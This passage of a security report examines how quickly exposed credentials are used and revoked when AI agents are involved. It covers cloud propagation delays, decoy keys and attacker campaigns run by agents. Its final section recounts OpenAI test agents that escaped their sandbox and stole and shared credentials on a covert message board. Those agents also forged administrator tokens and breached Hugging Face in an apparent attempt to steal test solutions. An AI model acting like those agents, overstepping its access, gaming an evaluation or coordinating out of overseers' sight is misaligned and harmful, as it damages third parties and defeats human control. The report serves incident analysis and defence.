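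The researchers built a monitor that collects the later evidence. It fixes the list of gateways, the expected calls and the observation period in advance, then reports the revocation as complete, partly enforced, indeterminate or violated. A receipt that arrives late cannot cancel a violation. In eight prepared cases, only one of which was a complete revocation, a rule that accepted C3 as completion gave seven false confirmations, a rule that accepted C4 gave five, and the monitor gave none. The researchers wrote both the cases and the monitor, so the result confirms the design but doesn't measure how often the simpler rules would fail in practice.

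The monitor covers only the gateways on its list. It also checks a narrower condition than Zhu and Wang's root-scoped quiescence, which includes credentials and jobs derived from the revoked permission. In the running example, the company could collect a receipt from every gateway and still overlook the database password that the assistant read from a file.

### Two hypotheses that failed

The study also reports two results unfavorable to the researchers. The first concerned how many messages it takes to repair missed notices. In a simulation of 1,000 gateways, the researchers compared ten ways of spreading revocations, including one that sends notices directly and adds an independent repair route. They set a limit of 8.1 messages per gateway beforehand.

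| Share of gateways cut off from notices | Method | Revoked calls accepted per gateway | Messages per gateway | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Direct notices with repair | 0.88 | 8.0 | Yes |
| 20% | Regular checks of a shared log | 50.5 | 6.0 | Yes |
| 50% | Direct notices with repair | 1.66 | 9.5 | No |
| 50% | Regular checks of a shared log | 50.5 | 6.0 | Yes |

Repair remained far more effective at 50% but exceeded the message limit. Whether that matters depends on the system. A company with a few dozen gateways could probably handle one or two extra messages for each, so the failure is mainly a reason not to call repair the best method in every case.

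The second hypothesis was that scheduling by risk would reduce harm by at least 30% compared with treating every case alike. Across 204 runs of MCPMark tasks, measured harm was slightly higher with the risk-based schedule, by 0.09 on the study's harm scale (95% interval −0.28 to 0.53). Because the interval includes zero, the result doesn't show that the schedule increased harm, but the study did not find the predicted reduction.

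### How long cloud providers accept deleted keys

A cloud customer cannot collect receipts from the provider's servers, so it can only measure the delay from outside. The delay arises because a large provider keeps copies of its access data on many servers and updates them gradually, a design known as eventual consistency. AWS says its management system shows a change at once, but the servers that authorise requests receive it after "several seconds or longer".

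In *IAM Persistence through Eventual Consistency*, Agavriloae puts that delay at about four seconds for both deleted keys and new rules that deny access. *Exploring Eventual Consistency amongst major cloud service providers*, a personal blog post from February 2026, adds informal tests of three other providers. The table lists these figures alongside measurements by Leon, whose Google tests were described in the previous section.

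| Change | Observed delay | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Google API key deleted | About 8 to 23 minutes, median about 16 | Leon, ten trials |
| Newer Gemini API key deleted | About 1 minute | Leon |
| Google service account key deleted | About 5 seconds | Leon |
| AWS key deleted or access denied | About 4 seconds | Agavriloae |
| Google service account disabled | About 5 seconds | *Exploring Eventual Consistency* |
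| Microsoft Entra ID user disabled | 9 and 14 seconds | *Exploring Eventual Consistency*, two runs |
| Alibaba Cloud access denied | About 7 seconds | *Exploring Eventual Consistency*, one run |

The blog's figures are the weakest, because its author ran few trials and in some of them checked the account only about once a second. The Entra ID result also seems to conflict with Microsoft's warning that access tokens may keep working for an hour. The blog attributes the faster cut-off to a Microsoft feature that notifies participating services when an administrator disables a user. Other applications could still accept the token for the full hour, and Microsoft tells customers to expect delays of up to 15 minutes even with participating services.

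The long delay for Google API keys appears to depend on the type of key. Leon saw the same behaviour with keys for Google's mapping and data-analysis services, and a check some weeks later found it again. Over the period in which deleted keys still worked, Google accepted a median of about 49% of requests from the eastern United States and Europe, and 22% from south-east Asia. Even the lower rate offers little protection, because five requests would all fail only about 29% of the time if each succeeded or failed independently. Leon could not tell whether faster requests would have found servers that accepted the key for longer.

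As Leon understood it, Google at first declined to act on his report because it saw the delay as a known property of the system. It later reopened the report and gave the problem its most urgent priority level. According to Agavriloae, AWS has stopped customers' deleted keys from creating new keys but has left the other delays in place. AWS's *Troubleshoot IAM* advises customers to verify that a change has spread before production work depends on it.

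When an AWS account is compromised, Agavriloae recommends first applying an organisation-level block, which the account cannot alter, and then deleting keys and ending sessions. He describes the block as immediate but gives no timings.

A company has more control over delays in systems it runs itself. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes an intermediary that carries out agents' requests and checks every five seconds whether their authority has been revoked. In its revocation test, the intermediary began refusing all requests an average of 2.6 seconds after revocation, and 5.2 seconds at most. These figures fit the five-second interval, because a revocation that can arrive at any moment between checks waits an average of 2.5 seconds, plus a little network time. The intermediary also refused every request in 1,000 test cases where it was cut off from revocation data for longer than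 its stored copy remained valid.

Quickly rejecting old credentials also cuts off legitimate programs that still hold them. *Nexus* (2026), which presents software for running agents across cloud machines and phones, tested what happens when a server replaces a phone's token while the phone still holds the old one. All six phones with an unchanged token completed a queued command within about 11 seconds, but none of the six with a replaced token did. The server rejected every attempt to use the old token, and each phone stopped synchronising until the researchers paired it again. An operator who replaces many tokens at once therefore needs a quick way to reconnect legitimate devices.

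### Planted credentials in a code repository

In 2026 GitGuardian tested how an agent searches for exposed secrets. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets* presents the results in GitGuardian's voice. The researchers hid nine credentials in configuration files, earlier versions of files and side branches of a simulated code repository. They gave access to the repository to an agent running ARTEX, an open-source framework for testing a system's security by attacking it.

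This copy of ARTEX had no special tool for finding secrets. Some prompts told the agent to look for exposed secrets, while others asked it only to assess the repository's security. In every run where the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine credentials. It began searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when the prompt did not mention credentials.

The agent used standard commands for searching text and reading a project's history to recover an AWS key that a developer had supposedly removed in the next change. The result is plausible even though GitGuardian sells secret-detection software, because any developer with the same access could have run those commands.

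The result covers only "every run where the agent investigated", so it is not a success rate for all attempts. Looking for secrets is also a natural part of a security assessment, so the test doesn't show that an agent with an unrelated task, such as the release assistant, would look for them.

The model declined to use the credentials it found, so the experiment measured only discovery. The refusal should not reassure an operator much, because the agent had already read the secrets, which may remain in its transcript or in the records of an outside AI service. An operator also cannot count on every model to refuse, since attackers have used ARTEX with real leaked credentials, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026).

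### Decoy keys that trigger revocation

Because agents may pick up keys they find, a defender can plant a decoy key that no legitimate program needs and treat any use of it as an alarm. *Optional Traps* (Ghifiardi, 2026) tested this idea with small models running on a local computer. The agent's task was to export the records from a mock records service that had a debugging page.

The main study had 60 sessions, 20 under each of three conditions. With the real service key on the debugging page, the agent exported the records in all 20 sessions. It never succeeded when the page was gone or contained a decoy key. If the combined defence had made no difference, the chance of all 20 pairs of sessions differing in the same direction would have been 2 × (1/2)²⁰, or about two in a million.

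Removing the real key was enough to prevent the exports, and adding a decoy prevented no more of them. The decoy did help with detection, since the agent used it in 19 of 20 sessions and the gateway then blocked the agent. The instructions told the agent where to look, so the study measured what the agent did with a key, not whether it could find one. In an earlier trial, a larger model ignored decoys in both sessions because a real key was easier to reach, so an agent may be searching for keys even when no decoy has been touched.

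A third test measured how quickly an alarm can lead to a refusal. An attacker who held a valid token for the records service logged in to a decoy service on Google Cloud. The records service refused the attacker's next export no more than 303 milliseconds after the login began, and a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. The response was this fast because nobody had to approve the block. However, the gateway blocked the client for 15 minutes and did not invalidate the token. A copy of the token on another machine could still have worked, so the operator would also have to revoke it.

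### Why assigned credentials are a poor guide

Ghifiardi also ran groups of attacking agents alongside one legitimate agent. In one run, the legitimate agent had the correct key in its prompt, yet it opened the debugging page, used the decoy key it found there and lost its access. In another, it saw the decoy and did not use it. Two runs with small models cannot show how common this behaviour is, but the first shows that an agent with a working credential can still use another one it finds. The agent at PocketOS similarly used a token from a file unrelated to its task.

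Responders therefore can't assume that an agent holds only the credentials it was assigned. GitGuardian's agent missed one of the nine planted credentials, but nobody could safely predict which one an agent would miss next time, which is another reason to revoke every credential it can reach.

In the running example, an hour passes before anyone orders the revocation. An agent that starts searching within 13 seconds could have read the shared configuration file long before then. Faster revocation would shorten the time the agent could use the passwords in that file, but only removing them beforehand would have kept it from reading them.

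## Field measurements and surveys of how quickly exposed credentials are used and withdrawn

GitGuardian's agent found planted credentials but declined to use them. Attackers do use the credentials they find, and reports from 2026 give some idea of how quickly. Evidence on how quickly owners withdraw exposed credentials covers a longer period and shows that many keep working for years.

### Microsoft's five-minute case

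Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes attackers who ran ARTEX, the framework from GitGuardian's test, to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets, which applications use to prove their identity to a login service. The attackers' agents signed in as the applications and then acted inside the organisations that used those applications. Jones (2026), in *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets*, adds that from 28 October attackers used a single network address to sign in to organisations with leaked credentials that still worked.

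One agent began taking data from Azure Key Vault, Microsoft's secrets manager, five minutes after it started searching public code. According to Help Net Security, some of its requests failed because of a technical error. The agent corrected the error and succeeded about 28 seconds later, without human help.

The five minutes began when the search started, not when the secret leaked. The secret might have been public for an hour or three years by then, so the case doesn't show how long an owner has to react to a new leak. GitGuardian's article on the case claims that the time between a leak and its first abuse has changed, but nobody measured that time here. The case does show that once an agent has found a working key, a person who has to read an alert and approve a revocation will probably be too late.

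Infobae's *Una IA pasó de buscar claves expuestas a robar datos* (2026) cautions that this was one observed case, not an average. GitGuardian's article ties the case to software called ARTEX, but Cybersecurity360's *Artex* says Microsoft attributed it only to agentic software in general.

Other published cases took longer, though the reported times cover different parts of an attack. Sysdig, a cloud security company, reports that an attacker stole a credential and was running code with administrator rights eight minutes later. Help Net Security reports a case from Google in which attackers needed 15 minutes to get from a compromised account to deep system access. Its article *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) describes a group called Storm-0940 that gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing its targets. *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks*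 mentions an intrusion at Barracuda that began with an unused cloud key.

| Case | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Key Vault | An agent starts searching public code | Data starts leaving the vault | 5 minutes |
| Sysdig | The attacker steals a credential | Code runs with administrator rights | 8 minutes |
| Google | The attacker controls an account | The attacker has deep system access | 15 minutes |
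| Microsoft, Storm-0940 | The group chooses its targets | The group has privileged access | Under 3 hours |
| Barracuda | The attacker starts with an unused cloud key | Someone detects the intrusion, with about ten accounts compromised | 44 hours |

Storm-0940 started by guessing passwords rather than using a leaked credential. It made more than 151,000 failed sign-in attempts, at up to 2,900 a minute, which gave defenders an obvious warning that a valid leaked key would not have. The FBI has also reported intrusions that took under three hours. But according to Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime*, the FBI's alert only summarises 11 earlier reports, so it may describe the same case and shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

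The table can't support an average. Security companies choose which incidents to publish, and a five-minute theft attracts more attention than a five-week one.

### Amazon's records of the ARTEX campaigns

Amazon's MadPot, a network of decoy systems, gathered unusually direct evidence of how attackers handle stolen keys. Some of the decoys imitate services that run language models. Attackers' agents sent these decoys requests containing the agents' working memory, including records of their attacks.

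In the largest campaign, agents took API keys from AI applications exposed on the internet, tested them and added the working ones to a shared pool. The pooled keys paid for the language models that ran the agents as they searched for more keys. In one credential-theft campaign, the operators told the agents to grade every credential by whether it worked and what it could reach.

Blocking the machine that stole a key is less useful when attackers pool stolen keys, because other machines may already be using that key. Only the key's issuer can stop all of them at once.

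An agent can wrongly record an attack as successful, and Amazon warns that the attackers did not necessarily breach every target listed in the records. The published accounts also omit how long the agents took to use each key. The length of the campaign is uncertain too. Cybernews reports that it began on 3 October and that Amazon disrupted it on 5 November. But *Agentic AI and Sustained Cyberattacks* gives those dates as the period in which the decoys captured requests, so the campaign could have started earlier.

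Google's findings suggest that other attackers work on a similar scale. Biometric Update's *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale* reports that one attacker took under six hours to plan, build and run a campaign that compromised thousands of credentials. Google separately found an attacker's server with more than 23,800 secrets and a system for checking them.

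### Decoy credentials

Decoy keys let researchers measure how quickly stolen credentials are used more reliably than real incidents do, because the researchers can record when someone takes a key and when someone first tries to use it.

*Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a small set of decoy servers with fake AWS credentials in their configuration files. The servers record which network address took a credential, and any attempt to use it in AWS raises an alert. *Compromised in 90 seconds* (CyberDesserts, 2026) reports a similar study on decoy AI servers over five days in May. Six independent attack systems took AWS keys and tested most of them in under 90 seconds.

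AWS reported similar behaviour in December. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026) describes an attacker that connected to a decoy MCP server whose tools offered cloud credentials. It used the right tool within 348 milliseconds of reading the tool descriptions and tested the credentials within ten seconds. It then carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes and set up scheduled tasks to keep its access. AWS reasons that a person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools and that a fixed script could not have used them at all, so it concludes with moderate confidence that the attacker was an autonomous agent.

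AWS also measured the time between a new decoy going online and its first visitor arriving. The median fell from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes in 2026, and the fastest visitor arrived after 87 seconds. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) calls this the time to the first attack, whereas Computertrends calls it the time to first contact, and a first contact might be only a scan.

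Together, these studies suggest that someone who accidentally puts a key on a public server may have a couple of hours before a thief arrives, and then probably less than 90 seconds before the thief tries the key. The estimate is rough because the figures come from different decoys and the first visitor may not take anything.

It also doesn't carry over to keys in less public places. Researchers put decoys where attackers are likely to look, and the times to first use cover only keys that someone took. An attacker may never find the client certificate on the release assistant's build machine without first getting into the machine. *LLMjacking in the Wild*, by the security vendor Entro, gives some evidence for keys posted on public platforms. Entro exposed valid AWS keys there and saw bots check the keys' permissions and try to run AI models with them.

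Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries* describes 59 runs of ARTEX in AWS that tested decoys as alarms. The agent touched a decoy in every run, usually within five minutes. Tracebit sells decoys and set up the test itself, so the detection rate may be lower elsewhere. Microsoft's attacker was already taking data after five minutes, so even an alarm this fast may come too late to prevent the first theft.

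### How long attackers keep their access

The damage from a stolen credential often continues after its first use. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, had an agent dashboard exposed to the internet. Biometric Update reports that an attacker got the agent to reveal the key for its model provider and then used the key for about three weeks. METR valued the consumed credits at about $600,000. If the attacker spent them at a steady rate, revoking the key after one week would have prevented about $400,000 of the loss.

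Elastic's *CyberStrikeAI hit AWS* describes a 16-day intrusion in which the attacker's software made 56 requests in 141 milliseconds. The intrusion involved eight AWS identities in four accounts, so revoking any one identity might have left the other seven working.

Sometimes an attacker explores for hours and then does most of the damage in minutes. Biometric Update's *Microsoft traces automated Azure destruction to compromised machine identities* describes an attacker who controlled two application identities. The attacker used one to make more than 300 successful discovery requests over about 15.5 hours, and the other to attempt more than 150 destructive or credential-related operations within 35 minutes, including over 100 attempts to delete storage accounts in about seven minutes.

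Nobody could have rotated a credential by hand during those seven minutes. Defenders might have had a chance during the long exploration, but only if they had noticed it and then disabled both identities. Microsoft found one identity's secret in a public GitHub issue but could not confirm that the attacker got in that way.

### How many leaked secrets still work

GitGuardian's *State of Secrets Sprawl* report for 2026 counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits during 2025, or about 78,500 a day. That was 34% more than in 2024. Many of these secrets may never have worked or may already have stopped working.

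Testing the same secrets twice gives a better measure of withdrawal. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets that it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked, Help Net Security reports. GitGuardian checks a secret by using it in a harmless request to the provider and seeing whether the provider accepts the request. This is much stronger evidence than asking owners whether they have revoked a secret, but it doesn't work for systems that can't be reached from outside, such as a password-protected database inside a company's network.

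The two tests were three to four years apart. If owners had withdrawn secrets at a steady rate, 64% survival over three and a half years would mean they withdrew about 12% of the remaining secrets each year. A steady rate is unlikely, however, because owners who notice a leak will probably act within days, while those who don't may never act.

The 64% figure overstates survival among leaked secrets in general because it excludes secrets that their owners revoked before GitGuardian's first test. It also doesn't measure what each secret can do; some may belong to abandoned test accounts, while others may open production databases.

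According to Infobae, GitHub scans the full history of repositories, including side branches, for secrets and tells owners in its documentation to replace an exposed credential immediately. The survival figure suggests that many owners never receive such a warning or don't act on it.

### Certificates after Heartbleed

The owners of the leaked credentials that GitGuardian found may not have known about the leaks. In April 2014, the Heartbleed flaw let researchers see how administrators respond to a widely publicized problem. The flaw, in the OpenSSL software that many websites use to encrypt connections, allowed anyone on the internet to read parts of a server's memory. That memory could contain the private key for the site's certificate, and reading it usually left no trace. Administrators had to repair the software, get a new certificate with a new private key, and revoke the old certificate.

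Zhang and colleagues (2014), in *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed*, tracked the certificates of the million most popular websites. Three weeks after Heartbleed was announced, more than 73% of the vulnerable certificates had not been reissued and more than 87% had not been revoked. Revocations dropped sharply at weekends, even just after the announcement, which suggests that people, not the certificate authorities' systems, caused the delay.

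Durumeric and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, scanned websites repeatedly, starting about two days after the Heartbleed announcement. Of the popular sites that were still vulnerable then, only about 10% replaced their certificates within the following month. Of those that did, only 19% also revoked the old certificate, and 14% kept the same private key. About 2% of the vulnerable sites (19% of 10%) therefore both replaced and revoked their certificates.

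Durumeric and colleagues found less certificate replacement than Zhang and colleagues, partly because the two studies covered different groups of sites. Durumeric and colleagues looked at sites that were still vulnerable, which excluded administrators who had repaired their servers in the first two days. Those administrators were probably also the quickest to replace certificates.

Both studies are more than ten years old. Many sites now renew certificates automatically, so replacement should be easier than it was in 2014. But someone still has to recognize that a key may have leaked, and a renewal tool that keeps the old key leaves a site in the same position as the 14%. The number of new certificates, keys or passwords is also a poor measure of recovery, because most of the sites that replaced a certificate left the old one valid.

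### What organisations report about themselves

Surveys can cover things that outsiders can't measure, such as whether a company has a list of its agents. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, surveyed 285 IT and security professionals in September and October 2025 for *Securing Autonomous AI Agents* (2026). Strata Identity, which sells identity software, commissioned the survey. Of the respondents, 18% said they were highly confident that their current identity systems could manage agents. About 21% said they kept a real-time register of their agents, and 28% said they could trace an agent's actions to a responsible person in every environment.

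These questions don't quite cover what an operator needs to know. A register may list every agent but omit the credentials each one can reach. An organization may also be able to trace an action to a person afterwards without having a named owner who can approve a revocation at night.

The alliance's older survey, *State of Non-Human Identity Security* (2024), which Astrix Security commissioned, asked 818 professionals more directly about revocation. Only 20% reported a formal process for removing and revoking API keys. This doesn't measure speed either, because a formal process may be slow and a small company without one may revoke a key within minutes.

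Self-reported readiness is weak evidence. A respondent can't count credentials that nobody has recorded, so a company with a poor inventory may honestly describe it as complete. Someone who has revoked keys only under calm conditions may underestimate how long revocation takes when the key's owner is away and an unknown program depends on the key. People who answer a survey on agent security may also be more interested in the subject than those who don't. And the sponsors sell products for the problem the survey measures, so they have a reason to ask questions that make it look large.

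Overconfident respondents make companies look more prepared than they are, while a sponsor's choice of questions may make them look less prepared. A company would learn more about its own readiness than from these surveys by choosing ten credentials at random and timing how long its staff take to find each owner, revoke the credential and confirm with a negative test that it no longer works.

### Does scheduled rotation help?

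If attackers can use a stolen key within seconds, replacing keys every 90 days may seem pointless. A short calculation shows how far this is true. Suppose a company replaces a key every *T* days, invalidates the old one each time, and leaks the key at a random moment in the cycle. The key then stays valid for *T*/2 days on average. The chance that the next rotation comes within *t* days of the leak is

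*t*/*T*, for *t* up to *T*.

With a 90-day cycle, a leaked key works for another 45 days on average. Five minutes is 1/288 of a day, so the chance that the key is rotated within five minutes of the leak is 1 in 25,920, or about 0.004%. The table applies the same formula to other cycles and to two longer periods from the incidents above.

| Time between rotations | Average remaining validity | Rotation within 5 minutes | Within 44 hours | Within 21 days |
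|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 45 days | 0.004% | 2% | 23% |
| 30 days | 15 days | 0.01% | 6% | 70% |
| 1 day | 12 hours | 0.3% | 100% | 100% |
| 1 hour | 30 minutes | 8% | 100% | 100% |

Critics are therefore right that rotation usually comes too late to prevent the first use of an exposed credential. Even hourly rotation would usually fail to stop a thief who uses the credential within five minutes of its exposure, and hourly rotation is practical only for credentials that programs renew automatically.

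Rotation limits how long an attacker keeps access, but a 90-day cycle would do so only slightly in a case like METR's, where access lasted three weeks. There is a 23% chance that a rotation would fall within those three weeks, and it would then halve the access time on average, so the expected reduction is about two and a half days out of 21. Daily rotation would have reduced the expected access to 12 hours.

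The 90-day cycle is much more useful against old leaks. If every owner in GitGuardian's sample had rotated on that schedule, none of the secrets from 2022 would have worked in 2026, and an agent searching public code would have found thousands of unusable keys. In Microsoft's five-minute case, rotation during the attack was almost impossible, but an earlier rotation might have disabled the secret before the agent found it. That depends on the age of the leak, which the published accounts don't give.

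The calculation may overstate the benefit of rotation. Developers may be most likely to leak a key soon after creating it, while setting up a program, and the key would then stay valid for closer to 90 days than 45. Rotation also achieves nothing if the new key goes into the same exposed file, and it does not remove anything an intruder has already set up, such as the scheduled tasks in AWS's decoy study.

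Scheduled rotation can also cause outages. A company with 1,000 keys on a 90-day cycle must perform about 4,000 rotations a year. If one in 200 breaks a program that nobody had recorded, the company will have 20 outages a year. It might do better to automate renewal for the most powerful keys and revoke the others as soon as a scan or decoy detects a leak. A revocation that has to wait for a weekly maintenance window takes three and a half days on average. That is shorter than the 45-day average wait in a 90-day cycle, but every attacker in the table of incidents acted much faster.

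The reason for NIST's advice on passwords doesn't apply to API keys, although people sometimes cite that advice as an argument against rotating them. The 2025 revision of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* tells services not to make people change their passwords periodically, although they must force a change if there is evidence of compromise. People who have to change a password regularly tend to choose a weaker one or alter a single character, so an attacker who knows the old password can often guess the new one. A computer generates API keys at random, so an old key gives no clue to its replacement.

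NIST's advice for agents is the opposite. Biometric Update reports that NIST wants agents' credentials to be issued dynamically and to stay valid only as long as the agent needs them. In the running example, the release manager should keep her own account password until there is a reason to change it. The supplier's API key is a random string that only programs use, so the company can replace it on a schedule without making it weaker.

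## Incidents in which AI agents obtained credentials

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took credentials from OpenAI and from Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI revoked the credentials it knew about on 5 July, and eight days later the agents had administrator access again. Both companies published times for many of the events, so readers can follow individual credentials from theft to withdrawal. In two other cases, at METR and at the company behind the Drift chat assistant, outsiders took credentials from AI systems.

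### One credential for many agents

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. They had no direct internet access, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the activity to an internal research model and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the agents were trying to steal the test's solutions. The agents took credentials to get those solutions.

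The agents got software packages from an internal copy of JFrog Artifactory, and OpenAI had given many of their workloads the same credential for it. From May onwards, agents used this credential to leave notes for one another in Artifactory without having to break in. The notes grew into a message board where agents later posted tokens and keys.

Because workloads shared the credential, OpenAI could not revoke one agent's copy without cutting off every other workload that used it. OpenAI also could not tell from the credential alone which agent had made a request.

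### The first revocation

On 26 June agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to turn the shared credential into an administrator credential. Within 22 minutes they had created two administrator accounts. A monitoring alert the next day led responders to the ExploitGym run, and they noticed the message board, but on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. The agents kept their access until their activity overloaded Artifactory late on 4 July.

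*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists the revocation of the agents' credentials under 4 July, along with the outage. Willison compiled the timeline from a video of OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI's more precise written report puts the revocation a day later. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC on 5 July, then took Artifactory offline and revoked the agents' credentials. They brought a rebuilt copy online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July, after removing the shared credential from new workloads and blocking the vulnerable functions.

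OpenAI reports no later use of the revoked credentials, so the revocation may have worked. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July, which suggests the repair had closed at least some of the old routes. But OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, and at 00:06 on 8 July agents reached the public internet again, 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

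Responders had revoked existing credentials but had not fully controlled how new ones were issued. On 9 July the rebuilt Artifactory issued anonymous access tokens that were valid for a year. The agents failed to turn these into administrator tokens, but four days later they gained administrator access another way.

OpenAI also says that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't understand the message board's significance at the time, although responders had seen it on 27 June. They therefore repaired a compromised server but didn't address how agents passed information to one another. The internal model had been in training while agents could use the old board, and agents running on that model created a new board on 8 July. Rotating credentials could not have removed a habit the model had learned in training.

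### Credentials that belonged to other people

Once the agents could reach the internet, they could use any working credential that someone had left in public. OpenAI found that, before the July break-in, an agent used one exposed Hugging Face user token on 13 May and agents used six on 26 May.

On 9 July agents found a login in a public archive of leaked text. It was for an account at a service that OpenAI calls Organization 1. The agents uploaded their first file 45 minutes later and used the account for four days to store attack files and more credentials. On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset, confirmed that they allowed changes to the users' accounts, and posted them on the message board.

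OpenAI later found that its agents had used four outside accounts in the incident, each at a different service, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agent Used Exposed Credentials Across Four Services During Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The agents sent traffic through one account, stored data in another and only read from the other two.

OpenAI could not revoke these credentials because it had not issued them. It could only notify the owners and the services. It also could not have inventoried them in advance, because the inventory would have had to include every working credential on the public web. OpenAI's only control over this part of the problem was the agents' network access.

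### What the agents took at Hugging Face

The agents used the exposed user tokens and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to reach its production servers, where they found much more powerful credentials. The table shows selected events from OpenAI's timeline.

| Time (UTC) | Credential | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | Credentials held by a production server | The server disclosed its settings to an agent |
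| 11 July, 05:04 | Production and cloud credentials | An agent posted them on the message board |
| 11 July, 19:32 | Private key for code repositories | An agent found it and marked it for later use |
| 11 July, 20:18 | Key to the company's private network (VPN) | An agent copied it |
| 11 July, 21:06 | User token for the staff messaging platform | Agents confirmed that it worked |
| 12 July, 09:50 | Token forged with Hugging Face's own signing material | The internal storage service accepted it |
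| 12 July, 16:18 | Database passwords, a cloud account key and dozens of other companies' API keys | Agents copied them from production servers |
| 12 July, 22:59 | The VPN key again | Agents used it to connect an outside machine to the private network |
| 13 July, 00:50 | Access to code repositories | Agents copied source code through the VPN |

The first production credentials reached the message board 26 minutes after the server disclosed them. After that, stopping the agent that had obtained them would have achieved little. One GPT-5.6 agent took a production credential from the board and used it to read protected data, without having to break into a server itself. Agents also posted encrypted copies of production secrets on public Hugging Face pages, and agents in other evaluations downloaded and decrypted them.

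Revoking a credential late can still help. Agents held the VPN key for almost 27 hours before they used it to connect the outside machine. If Hugging Face had revoked the key within a day, that connection would have failed, although the agents might have found another route to the source code.

### Hugging Face's response

Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to its *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), whose summary Schneier quotes. The last took place at 14:14 on 13 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* places it after the security team had cut network access. This order suggests that cutting the network did more to end the intrusion than rotating credentials did, but the exact times of the revocations are too unclear to prove it.

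On 16 July, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had revoked and replaced the affected credentials and begun a broader precautionary rotation of secrets. It also advised users to replace their access tokens. The disclosure doesn't give the number of secrets or a completion date for that rotation. Hugging Face apologised for "any disruption" but didn't describe any, so the disclosure offers no evidence on whether the rotation exposed hidden dependencies.

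The incident gives useful evidence on how to locate stolen credentials quickly. The company had language models read the full log of the agents' actions and list the credentials the agents had touched. By its own estimate, this took hours instead of the usual days. Commercial models refused the task at first because the logs contained real attack commands, so the team ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines. This also kept the credentials in the logs from reaching an outside AI provider.

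A list compiled this way can cover only the actions that investigators recovered, so broader rotation was sensible even though the company had an unusually detailed log.

Most of the intrusion took place over a weekend. Hugging Face later changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. It doesn't say the weekend delayed its response, but the change suggests that weekend alerting was a weak point.

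### A stolen signing key and a second group of agents

At 08:46 on 13 July, agents exploited a different flaw to steal the key that OpenAI's Artifactory used to sign administrator tokens. They forged a token, and Artifactory accepted it. Half an hour later, they were using the token to list the service's users and permissions. OpenAI did not detect this at the time.

On 19 July, agents running on another unreleased model found the signing material in a part of Artifactory that anyone on the network could read without logging in. Earlier agents had left it there, along with code for forging tokens. The new agents forged their own administrator token, and Artifactory accepted that too.

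These agents had not taken part in the original theft, so shutting down the first group would not have prevented the forgery. Deleting the leftover files would not have been enough either, because agents had also sent the key to an outside site. OpenAI had to make Artifactory stop trusting the key or stop using Artifactory. OpenAI observes that agents with the key did not need to maintain a hidden foothold.

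The key still worked six days after the theft because nobody had discovered the theft and ordered a revocation.

### The second response

A monitoring alert at 12:03 on 19 July led OpenAI to discover the agents' activity. The agents kept gaining access while staff investigated. At 14:43 they used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets from OpenAI's secrets manager, including keys for Artifactory and credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. At 16:48 an agent created a new administrator account. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert.

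Responders deleted the new account at 00:55 on 20 July. In the first hours of that day they removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used as a message board. Agents could still have forged administrator tokens after the accounts were removed unless the signing key was also replaced, and replacing the key alone would have left the accounts in place. OpenAI then blocked the research environment's access to Artifactory and later removed the service from it. Cutting off access was a more certain remedy than replacing the key, but only a company that can manage without the service can do this.

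The 956 secrets were a larger problem, because replacing them at ten minutes each would take one person almost 160 hours. Willison writes that OpenAI began revoking affected credentials on 19 July, but OpenAI doesn't specify in its report how many of the 956 it replaced, whether any programs broke, or whether anyone tested the old secrets.

Later on 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from the account at Organization 1. They asked Hugging Face to rotate them and learned that it had already rotated two during its own response. Willison describes the credentials as already revoked, but OpenAI reports only that two had been rotated, which leaves the status of any others unclear.

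This conversation helped OpenAI recognise that its own agents might have attacked Hugging Face. Three days earlier, OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. A company that records which credentials it rotated, and why, can help other organisations recognise that they are investigating the same attack.

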